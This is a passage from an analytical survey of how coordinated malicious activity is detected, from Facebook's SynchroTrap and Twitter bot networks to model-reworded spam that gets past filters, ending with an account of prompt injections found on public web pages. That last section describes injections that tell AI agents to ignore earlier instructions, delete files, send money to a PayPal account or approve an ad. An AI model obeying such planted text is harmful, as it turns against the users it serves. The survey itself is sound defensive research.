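BotMiner could use only network traffic, but a social platform can track everything its accounts do, including which pages they like, whom they follow and when they do so. In the early 2010s, most detectors used this information to evaluate accounts one at a time. Some looked for accounts with few connections to real users. Others used classifiers trained on accounts already known to be malicious.

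*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) explains that these detectors missed stolen accounts, which look well connected because they have their real owners' friends and history. A classifier may also not recognise an attack with unfamiliar features. Of the malicious accounts Facebook reviewed for promoting rogue apps, attackers had stolen 64.3% with malware or by tricking their owners, and only 28.6% were fakes.

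Coordinated accounts were easier to recognise as a group than one at a time. In one case, 450 accounts uploaded photos advertising diet pills over a week, switching among a few internet addresses. A single upload might not attract attention, but the group's pattern differed from that of 450 randomly chosen normal accounts, which uploaded photos at scattered times from a much wider range of addresses.

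Facebook already had a system, CopyCatch, that looked for accounts liking the same pages at around the same time. It was based on the assumption that an account could perform an action only once, which is true of liking a page but not of logging in or uploading photos. The computation it needed grew exponentially when accounts repeated an action. Cao's team, from Duke University and Facebook, designed SynchroTrap to handle repeated actions as well.

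### How SynchroTrap compared accounts

For each action, SynchroTrap records the account, the time and an object that the attacker would find hard to vary. For likes, follows and app installations, the object is the target, such as the page the account liked. For logins and photo uploads, it is the IP address the account used. Actions by two accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

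The similarity of two accounts is the Jaccard overlap again, this time computed on actions. If the accounts performed a and b actions, and m of these matched, then

similarity = m / (a + b − m)

Suppose three accounts like these pages on the same day:

| Page | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 10:00 | 10:10 | 18:30 |
| Gym | 10:20 | 10:45 | 10:50 |
| Hotel | 11:05 | 11:30 | – |
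| Florist | 15:00 | – | – |
| Cinema | – | 20:00 | – |
| Museum | – | – | 12:00 |

With a one-hour window, accounts 1 and 2 match on the bakery, the gym and the hotel, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3), or 0.6. Accounts 1 and 3 both liked the bakery and the gym, but they liked the bakery more than eight hours apart. That leaves one match, so their similarity is 1 / (4 + 3 − 1), or 0.17. Accounts 2 and 3 also score 0.17. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore link accounts 1 and 2 and leave out account 3. If SynchroTrap ignored the times, accounts 1 and 3 would score 0.4.

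The program links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above the threshold, then groups the linked accounts. It compares behaviour over a longer period, such as a week, so a single burst of similar activity counts for less. Facebook kept its thresholds secret.

### Two million accounts in a month

Cao and colleagues studied what SynchroTrap caught in August 2013:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
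|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Facebook app installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Facebook photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Facebook logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's security team measured SynchroTrap's precision by inspecting random samples of the accounts it flagged. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed. For likes, follows and logins, Facebook could compare SynchroTrap's results with those of other systems, and about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap found were ones the other systems had not.

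SynchroTrap's precision was high partly because it discarded small groups. The security team had found that almost all accounts in groups of more than 200 were malicious, so it used that number as the cut-off. A campaign with 50 accounts would have gone undetected however closely they acted together, and an injection campaign might need far fewer than 50 agents.

Facebook also limited the harm from mistakes. It asked suspicious accounts to pass a CAPTCHA or a text-message check, and it cancelled only the actions that matched at least one action of every other account in the group. The owner of a stolen account could therefore keep most of their own likes. But attackers or owners could pass the check, and the account could then be misused again. Depending on the activity, SynchroTrap caught 5% to 15% of accounts twice.

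These figures are now 13 years old, but coordinated accounts are still common. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X that published 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026.

### What it costs to act separately

Cao's team thought attackers' accounts acted together for economic reasons. Machines and internet addresses cost money, so attackers reused them, and customers wanted a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. Spreading the same actions over more weeks or more addresses would have reduced the attackers' profit.

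The team also tried to prove that SynchroTrap limits the damage even if an attacker has unlimited accounts. If a detection period contains w time windows, the number of accounts that can act on one object undetected is less than the number of ways to choose half of the windows. A week has 168 one-hour windows, so this limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to be useful in practice. The true limit is lower, because the proof allows accounts to overlap much more than a real threshold would.

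The economic argument is better, but like the similar one for BotMiner, it is weaker if each hijacked agent only has to act once. Two accounts with one action each have a similarity of 0 or 1, so a coincidental match gets the same score as a coordinated one.

### Networks built from other kinds of behaviour

SynchroTrap compares actions on the same object at about the same time. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general method that can use almost anything accounts have in common. An investigator chooses a suspicious kind of behaviour, such as sharing the same links. The method then lists which accounts shared which links, calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, keeps the strongest connections and picks out the groups of accounts they link.

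The researchers tried this on five sets of Twitter data:

| What the accounts shared | Setting | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Account names | Accounts checked with a bot-detection service | Groups passing names around, including 23 accounts that took the same name within five days |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | Three groups with 315 accounts, some for and some against the protests |
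| Order of hashtags | 2018 US elections | 1,809 accounts, many of them using one gun-control app |
| Retweets | Syrian civil war | Separate groups supporting and attacking the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrencies | Groups promoting particular coins, along with other spam |

They expected spammers to paraphrase their posts with a language model such as GPT-2. They chose hashtags because a paraphrased post would probably still need the same ones to reach its audience.

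Many people share popular items independently, so a shared item isn't always strong evidence of coordination. For retweets and posting times, Pacheco and colleagues gave common items less weight, much as I-Match discarded common words. They also ignored accounts with too little activity and kept only the strongest 0.5% of connections, or 1% for images.

This last step finds the most similar accounts in a collection, but doesn't show that their similarity is unusual. Even if every account acted independently, some pairs would be in the top 0.5%. Pacheco and colleagues suggested shuffling the data to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, but left this for future work.

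### What counts as chance

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) ran this kind of test on 26 information operations (campaigns to manipulate public debate) whose accounts researchers had already labelled. For each pair of accounts and each item they shared, such as a hashtag or a post, they measured the time between the two accounts' actions. They then generated 100 random versions of those times. If none of the random versions put the actions as close together as the real ones, the pair got a p-value of 1/101 for that item. They then combined the p-values for all the items the pair shared.

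The result depends on how the random times are generated. The first and simplest method spreads actions evenly over the whole period, so two people who both post after work look coordinated. The second keeps each account's usual hours. The third draws times from everyone who shared the item, which allows for a popular post attracting many people at once. According to the researchers' theory, an operation should be easy to detect in 84% of cases with the first method, but in only 54% with the second and 36% with the third.

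Group size matters a great deal. Suppose that k of n accounts are coordinated, and each pair's score is −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. For small groups, the better of the two fast methods that Iannucci and colleagues analysed works when the coordinated pairs' average score exceeds

√n / (k − 1)

With 10,000 accounts and a group of 101, the average score must exceed 1, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.14. With a group of 11, it must exceed 10, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.00002. If agents' behaviour fits the same assumptions, 11 hijacked agents among 10,000 would have to behave extremely alike for a company to find them.

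In theory, combining four equally informative and independent kinds of behaviour would halve the required score. The real gain was smaller because accounts in the same operation did different things, and the typical pair had only one or two kinds of behaviour in common.

The most important result is that dense groups, which many detectors treat as evidence of coordination, often contained few of the operation's accounts. Using the method that allowed for accounts' usual hours, Iannucci and colleagues identified 51 cases where the operation should have been undetectable. Their test still reported a significant group in 46 of them, but only 18 of those groups contained clearly more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. When they combined all kinds of behaviour, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the reported group belonged to the operation. The other accounts had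 something in common other than the campaign the researchers were looking for.

Oddly, the simpler models of chance best recovered the labelled accounts. Iannucci and colleagues suspect this is because the platforms had caught operations that weren't hiding their timing. Detectors tested on known operations may therefore do worse against careful ones.

### Real people who act together

A group of accounts may be harmless even when chance can't explain their similar behavior. Activists agree on a hashtag, fans promote a new album on the same evening, and news channels report the same event within minutes. The largest hashtag group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through a gun-control app. Their messages were coordinated, but that doesn't show that the accounts were fake or their owners malicious. Share buttons on news articles can also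 produce identical posts from people who don't know each other.

Facebook chose to ban deception instead of coordination. In July 2018, its head of cybersecurity policy announced that it had removed eight pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (Gleicher, 2018). *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reports that the company removed more than 50 networks under this policy in the year to October 2019.

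The meaning of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" has changed. *Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’* (2024), notes on a talk by the media researcher Richard Rogers, gives the original definition as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* reports that Facebook later narrowed the definition to require fake accounts that mislead users. Facebook argued that content was an unreliable signal because deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts, and real people unknowingly share posts created by campaigns.

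This protects political volunteers who post under their own names, but it requires evidence about who controls an account, which similarity between accounts can't provide. The boundary is also unclear. In the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek argues that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, so a platform must make value judgements about where to draw the line.

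*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties, and notes that detectors have been much better at finding coordination than at distinguishing harmful groups from harmless ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on harmless people who post as often as bots do, since random samples of ordinary users make detection look easier than it is. It also recommends sending uncertain cases to human reviewers.

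Facebook's solution wouldn't work for AI agents. An agent that follows an injected instruction is a real agent with a legitimate owner, so there is no fake account to find. The defender would instead have to show where the instruction came from.

### The fox8 botnet

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) describe a network of Twitter accounts that probably used ChatGPT to write their posts. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase bots sometimes posted by accident when the model refused a request. Most of the 9,112 accounts they found probably belonged to people discussing ChatGPT, but some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The researchers then collected all the accounts that linked to any of these sites, 1,140 in total.

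The accounts looked normal individually. Botometer, which considers more than 1,000 features of an account, recognised almost none of them as bots. OpenAI's detector of machine-written text did fairly well in a test with equal numbers of bots and humans, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. Researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that seemed suspicious.

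The connections between the accounts were more revealing. Each bot followed about 13 others, and that number varied much less than it does among real users. Pairs of bots were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as pairs of other accounts that had posted the same phrase. The three websites also shared an internet address, and their owner had registered them within two days of each other. Only about 3% of the bots' posts linked to these sites, so a defender checking a few posts from each account would probably have missed the connection.

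*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tests several signals on fox8 and on 32 information operations. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), where 1 is perfect.

| Signal | fox8 | Average for 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Retweeting the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Posting at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
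| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Changes in an account's behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In the fox8 test, retweets and timing may have separated bots from humans by the dates of their posts, so the test does not establish that these signals expose bots whatever they write. The human accounts came from datasets collected years before ChatGPT existed, and a person whose posts date from 2018 could not have retweeted a post from 2023. The much lower scores for the information operations are a better guide, because the normal accounts there were active in the same periods as the operations.

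The researchers devised the last signal in the table themselves. They wrote each account's actions as a string of letters, split the string into sessions at long pauses, and measured how much each session differed from the one before. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways. But the researchers trained the classifier on labelled accounts from the same campaign as the accounts they tested it on, so the test doesn't show whether the method can discover a new campaign, only that it can help find more members of a known one.

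### Campaigns that reword every post

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers added artificial campaigns to real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in summer 2025. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, plus one or four posts that promoted the campaign's invented claims. The researchers knew which channels belonged to a campaign, which is rarely possible with real operations.

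They varied the wording, timing and links to see which signals survived. These are the AUCs for distinguishing campaign channels from real ones:

| Signal | Favourable case | After the campaign changed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 when each channel reworded its posts |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 | About 0.5 without a shared link |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 when posts were spread over six hours |
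| Similar words within six hours | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 without such names |
| Similar embeddings within six hours | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one a day and no distinctive names |

The first three signals disappeared as soon as the attacker stopped producing them, which took almost no effort. Embeddings worked much better, even connecting campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

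Posting less often hid campaigns more effectively. The detector's AUC was 0.87 or 0.94 for the two campaigns that did this, but its ten most suspicious channels included, on average, one campaign channel or fewer. To catch 80% of the harder campaign, it had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. With 195 real channels and ten campaign channels, that means about 32 false alarms for eight correct detections.

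The reason is how the detector scores channels. For each pair of channels, it counts the similar posts and divides that count by the square root of the product of the two channels' post totals. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest connections. Suppose each campaign post has one match in every other campaign channel. If each channel publishes four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day, each connection is worth 4/14 and a channel scores about 1.4. With only one campaign post a day, each connection is worth 1/11 and the score falls to about 0.45. In a one-week sample of real channels with no campaign involved, about a tenth scored above 0.44.

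These false alarms affected some communities much more than others. The detector flagged about 30% of channels promoting alternative views of geopolitics and 29% of those that collect news from public sources, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Some groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The rates probably differ because the flagged channels often repeat the same news agencies or each other.

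Antonakaki and Ioannidis then ran similar campaigns in a simulation where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. The embedding detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, partly because the campaign channels published more ordinary posts than before, which hid their messages better, but mainly because all the channels now sounded alike. A typical ordinary channel scored 6.1 in the simulation, compared with 0.14 in the real data.

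A company's AI agents already behave alike, so they may resemble the simulated channels more than the real ones. If so, a defender would do better to compare the text that agents receive, which strangers wrote, than the text they produce. An agent's output could also mislead a detector. In the simulation, ordinary channels that read the campaign's posts began to repeat its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as part of it. Similarly, an agent that merely summarises a malicious web page for its user could look like one that obeyed it.

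## Spam reworded by language models

The Telegram campaigns in that experiment were artificial, but real spammers also took up language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of this in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, analysing hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

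### How much spam models were writing

Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. To calibrate three detectors, Hao and colleagues assumed that people wrote practically everything sent before ChatGPT. Any of those older emails that a detector flags as machine-written is almost certainly a false positive, so the researchers could use them to measure each detector's false-positive rate. They also generated a varied set of emails with models to see how many the detectors would recognise.

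Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flags 1% of the older mail and 41% of current mail. If it recognises every machine-written email, models wrote about 40% of current mail. In general, if r is the share of mail it flags, f its false-positive rate and d the share of machine-written emails it recognises, the share that models wrote is

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

If this detector recognises only 90% of machine-written emails, the estimate rises to 45%. A detector that seldom flags human writing but misses some machine writing will therefore underestimate how much is machine-written, unless someone corrects for the misses.

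All three detectors showed a steady increase in model-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, the researchers estimated that by April 2025 models were writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) notes that these attacks usually target one senior person, so attackers have less need to produce text in bulk.

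The calibration assumes that human spammers still write as they did in 2022. If some have since picked up the polished style of machine-written text, the detectors may count their emails as machine-written. A detector may also flag an email that a person drafted and a model tidied up, so emails labelled "machine-written" may differ considerably in how much a model contributed.

These figures are now 20 months old, but MIT Technology Review still cited the spam estimate in February 2026, according to Barracuda (2026). *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, quotes a much higher figure from the security company KnowBe4, which found signs of language models in 82% of phishing emails (emails that trick people into giving away information or installing malware). The difference between 51% and 82% doesn't show a rise, because KnowBe4 looked at a different kind of email and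 Hao's team gave a lower bound.

The larger problem is that Hao's team saw only emails that Barracuda had caught. If Barracuda caught 95% of human-written spam but only 80% of machine-written spam, then a 51% share of the caught spam would mean a 55% share of all spam. If machine-written spam was easier to catch, the true share would be below 51%. The team's count of versions in a campaign could be much further off. If a spammer sent 100 versions and Barracuda recognised three, the team would count only three.

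### Evidence of several versions

Hao and colleagues found signs in the machine-written emails that attackers were using models both to polish their writing and to produce several versions of one message. Barracuda shows two spam emails that appear to be rewordings of each other and compares the practice to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends out two versions of an advertisement to see which does better. A spammer could be testing which version gets past more filters or persuades more people to click.

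The emails don't show that anyone was comparing results, because a spammer who only wanted to avoid sending identical copies would produce the same evidence. Hao told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. Better grammar is visible in the text, but evasion is harder to demonstrate from a collection made up entirely of emails the filter caught.

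The red marking also suggests that the two messages share much of their wording, because nearly all the text would be red if they were complete paraphrases. One pair can't show what most spammers do, but this one looks closer to the partial changes that Nilsimsa could withstand than to a full rewrite.

Models can produce much more variety than this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used five models to write emails based on people's social media posts and reports an average word overlap of only 0.20 to 0.23 between emails for the same person. Sentences A and C at the start of this report have about the same overlap (0.24), mostly from ordinary words. However, the emails were separate attempts to deceive one person, so they had less reason to resemble each other than rewordings of a single message would.

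Attackers changed their prose more than their methods of persuasion. Barracuda found that machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than human-written ones, but didn't differ significantly in urgency. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao concludes that attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the results may not hold for other languages.

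### Rewording spam to get past SpamAssassin

Laboratory tests can measure how often a reworded email gets through, which the Barracuda data can't. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested SpamAssassin, the free filter that Cutwail's operators had used to check their templates. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the body of old spam that SpamAssassin recognised, using less aggressive language but keeping every link. For comparison, they replaced typical spam words using a list of more than 750 terms.

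They ran the test twice, once with the emails' original headers (the technical fields that record things like the sender and route) and once with only a few basic headers:

| | Original headers | Basic headers only |
|---|---|---|
| Spam missed before any rewording | 904 of 2,361 (38.3%) | 1,902 of 2,091 (91%) |
| Caught spam that passed after word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |
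| Caught spam that passed after rewording by the model | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

The paper's headline figure of 73.7% comes from only 137 emails, in a test where SpamAssassin missed nine-tenths of the spam even before the model reworded it. When the original headers were in place, the filter's other checks still caught over 90% of the reworded emails. The comparison with word replacement is more convincing, because rewriting whole sentences helped spam get past the filter in both tests, while changing individual words had almost no effect in either.

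The spam was almost 20 years old, and SpamAssassin ran with its default settings. Josten and Weis acknowledge that the emails' age and the choice of filter may explain part of the result. They also replaced the senders' and recipients' addresses and delivered the emails to their own test server, so the filter couldn't use the real senders' past behaviour.

The average cosine similarity between an original email and its rewording was about 0.8, so the embeddings still captured much of their shared meaning. This is the most useful result for similarity detection, but the researchers didn't report how similar two unrelated spam emails were. Without that figure, a defender can't tell whether 0.8 is high enough to identify two emails as versions of the same message.

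GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. Refusals are weak protection, since an attacker can use a model that doesn't refuse. Criminals already had access to such models. Cloudflare's *Dispelling the Generative AI fear* describes forum users encouraging each other to write a rough draft in their own language and have WormGPT, a model sold for criminal use, turn it into fluent prose.

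### Tests of commercial filters

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, included two commercial filters, Gmail's and Proofpoint's. They sent 600 phishing emails in their original form, then two sets of rewordings by GPT-4o. For the first set, the model received only instructions. For the second, it also received three examples of phishing emails that the researchers had carefully rewritten. Only the subject and body changed. These are the shares of phishing emails that each filter missed:

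| Filter | Original | Reworded from instructions | Reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% |
| Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% |

(The paper appears to have swapped two columns of its results, so these percentages come from the number of missed emails out of 600.)

Rewording clearly helped spam evade detection, and examples of good rewording helped more, but even the best set failed about four times in five. The examples made little difference in a second test with 400 longer financial scams. Gmail missed 12.3% of the emails reworded from instructions and 12.8% of those reworded with examples, while Proofpoint missed 6.8% and 6.0%, respectively.

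For these rewordings, the researchers also told the model to make each request sound routine and to avoid urgency, deadlines and sums of money. Barracuda found no drop in urgency in the machine-written emails it caught. Either most attackers weren't making this change, or the emails of those who did were more likely to escape detection and so be missing from the data.

SpamAssassin's results depend heavily on the test. It missed 38% of the original emails in Josten and Weis's test, but 4% here. Gmail put 27 of the 600 legitimate emails (4.5%) in the spam folder. Few people would put up with that rate, so the test may have made all the emails look more suspicious than usual.

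Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* describes an experiment with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Gmail and Outlook let more of them through than Yahoo did, though the sample is too small to rank the providers with confidence. Such emails often contain no link, which gives a filter less to check.

Filters can also learn from reworded emails. When Afane and colleagues added reworded emails to the training data of three simple classifiers, accuracy on reworded phishing improved by 10% to 13%, and the best classifier reached 94.4%. Cloudflare, which filters email for companies, continuously uses language models to find new wordings in incoming mail and trains a smaller, faster model to recognise them, without waiting for users to report missed emails.

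Language models can also filter spam. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports that the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, zero false positives would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, which would mean a lot of lost mail for a large provider. Such a filter also judges each item separately, as an agent's guardrail does, so it could block every version of a message without connecting them.

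### What it costs to reword a message

Josten and Weis paid $2.45 to reword 1,443 emails, or about 0.17 cents each. Even that price can be too high for bulk spam, which earns very little per message. Rewording each of the almost 350 million pharmacy emails in the Storm study would have cost nearly $600,000 at that price, more than 200 times the value of the resulting sales.

A spammer can avoid most of this cost by sending each version to many people. A thousand versions would cost $1.70. By Hall's formula, a defender who relied on exact matching would then need thousands of reports to have a good chance of seeing every version. Even the least profitable spammers can therefore afford enough rewording to defeat exact signatures, but a unique message for every recipient was too expensive at 2024 prices.

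In an experiment published in 2026 as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,700 participants. To personalise an email, their software searched the web for the recipient's email address and used what it found to write the message. These emails cost about three cents each, more than generic ones, and got almost three times as many clicks. Generic emails did about equally well whether people or models wrote them, so the improvement came from the personal details, not the quality of the prose.

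An attacker who needs only a few hundred injections has even less reason to economise, because 300 unique versions at 0.17 cents each would cost 51 cents.

### When the text is no longer enough

Email providers judge a message by its sender and links as well as its text. They keep a record of how much spam has come from each internet address and domain, and are more suspicious of mail from senders with a bad record or none. They also check whether the domains in an email's links appear on blacklists. Rewording a message doesn't change the reputation of its sender or links. To escape a bad record, a spammer has to find new addresses and domains, which may be blacklisted within minutes, as Storm's domains often were.

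A test that uses old spam and a local server leaves out most of this. Links from 20 years ago are unlikely to be on a current blacklist, and a message from the researchers' own computer doesn't carry a spammer's reputation. To help measure what such information adds, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, generated 23,100 variants of real emails and included details of their links and attachments. They tested two language models as detectors, first with only the subject and body, then with the sender, links and attachments added.

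Data from company inboxes suggests that phishing campaigns often reuse the same infrastructure even when every email, link and file looks unique. The data, described in Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026), comes from the security company Cofense, which identified a malicious email every 19 seconds on average in 2025. A defender who compared only the links would miss the shared infrastructure, so it is worth checking which server each link leads to.

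Attackers also still use older tricks. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden, harmless text, some of it written by models. Filters can counter this by analysing only the text the recipient would see, as Vipul's Razor tried to do 20 years earlier.

Reputation is least useful against business email compromise, where the message may contain no link and may come from a colleague's stolen account. Injected instructions can evade reputation checks in the same way. If an attacker posts one as a review on a well-known shopping site, an agent receives it from a domain with an excellent reputation, but that reputation isn't based on the person who wrote the review. A defender can still check any link in the instruction.

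## Prompt injections found on the web and in public competitions

Researchers can look for prompt injections on public web pages without access to private messages. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for them in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month.

The search began with a program that picked out pages containing phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. Most of the pages that matched the phrases were harmless research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. A detector that groups similar texts would have the same problem, because an article quoting an attack contains the attack's words.

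Many of the real injections were pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries, promote their business or keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data, and some told the agent to delete the user's files. Most of the injections seemed to come from individuals who were experimenting or joking, and Google saw little sign of the advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025. One of the more elaborate promotional injections seemed to come from a marketing tool, which could produce similar text for many unrelated businesses.

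The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts. Chance could explain a rise from 50 to 66, but would be very unlikely to explain one from 500 to 660. One site adding the same text to more of its pages could also have caused the rise. The search also missed most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login.

### Thousands of injections with the same wording

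Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published the kind of counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion pages saved by Common Crawl in October 2025 for 3,963 known phrases. More than half of the matches were harmless, but they found injections on about eight pages in a million. Adding results from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 confirmed injections.

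To see how many injections were copies, they replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, reduced each injection to its set of meaningful words, and grouped those whose overlap exceeded 0.75. This gave 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. Hardly anyone had reworded the injections, so a simple word-overlap method of the kind developed in the 1990s can group most of them.

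However, the search could find only injections that contained familiar phrases or variants the researchers had made by swapping in synonyms. An injection that a language model had completely reworded would probably match none of these, so the results can't show how common such injections are. Khodayari and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound.

The number of injections also says little about the number of people behind them. These are five of the ten templates found on the most pages (a host is roughly one website):

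| What the injection asks for | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story on a given topic | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to another site | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Repeat a fixed text forever | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| Treat this page as the best source on its topic | 541 | 540 | 1 |

Four of the ten templates each appeared on a single host. Counting pages would suggest hundreds of attacks where one site owner had probably added a line to a page design.

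The instruction to repeat a text forever is harder to interpret. It appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host. Those counts nearly match the counts for one unusual HTTP header, a field that a server sends along with a page, so the servers were probably sending the instruction in that header. One operator may run all of them, or many administrators may have copied the same settings, and the wording would be identical either way. Khodayari and colleagues say their data doesn't show coordination.

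Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl, often to disrupt or turn away programs that copy their content. User comments, which outsiders can post on someone else's site, accounted for less than 2%. Most of the injections weren't attempts to hijack an agent for profit, and only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract secrets.

The injections were also long-lasting. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Detectors like SynchroTrap, which look for many accounts acting at about the same time, would have little synchronized activity to detect if most injections stay in place for months.

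The injections rarely worked, at least in a simple test. The researchers gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 attempts, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. An attacker whose injections usually fail has a reason to improve them, and may change their wording while doing so.

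### Shared templates and shared accounts

Security companies have published more detailed accounts of individual injections. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks described 12 cases and 22 techniques found by its research team, Unit 42. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Its author had hidden them using tiny text, encoded text and several languages, among other methods. All 24 had the same goal, but a defender might count them separately or, after comparing their wording, sort them into several unrelated groups. Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a real ad reviewer.

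In another case, two websites with similar names contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to the same PayPal account. This is good evidence that the same author wrote both, because someone who copied the injection to make money would have put in their own account.

The evidence for coordination is weaker in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 article from the security company Forcepoint. The article examines injections on ten websites and concludes that shared templates across several domains "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation", but it names only one site that used the supposed template. Forcepoint also found its examples by searching for four standard phrases, so some shared wording was inevitable. The injections had little else in common. One asked for a poem about corn, one promoted a consultant and one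 tried to delete files.

One of Forcepoint's ten sites is also one of the two that shared the PayPal account, so combining the two companies' lists would count it twice. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

People who use the same tool can produce similar prompts without coordinating. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button sent the visitor's AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools were available for this purpose. A defender who treated the prompts as one campaign because they shared a method and an aim would be assuming that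 the 31 companies worked together.

Two cases reported in July 2026 fit the definition of a campaign better. The security company Zscaler documented both (Paganini, 2026, *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*). In the first, a website posed as documentation for a Python library to trick coding agents into making a payment. In the second, a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained text telling AI models that it was legitimate. Zscaler tested 26 models on both. Four failed to act appropriately in the first case, and two misjudged the website in the second.

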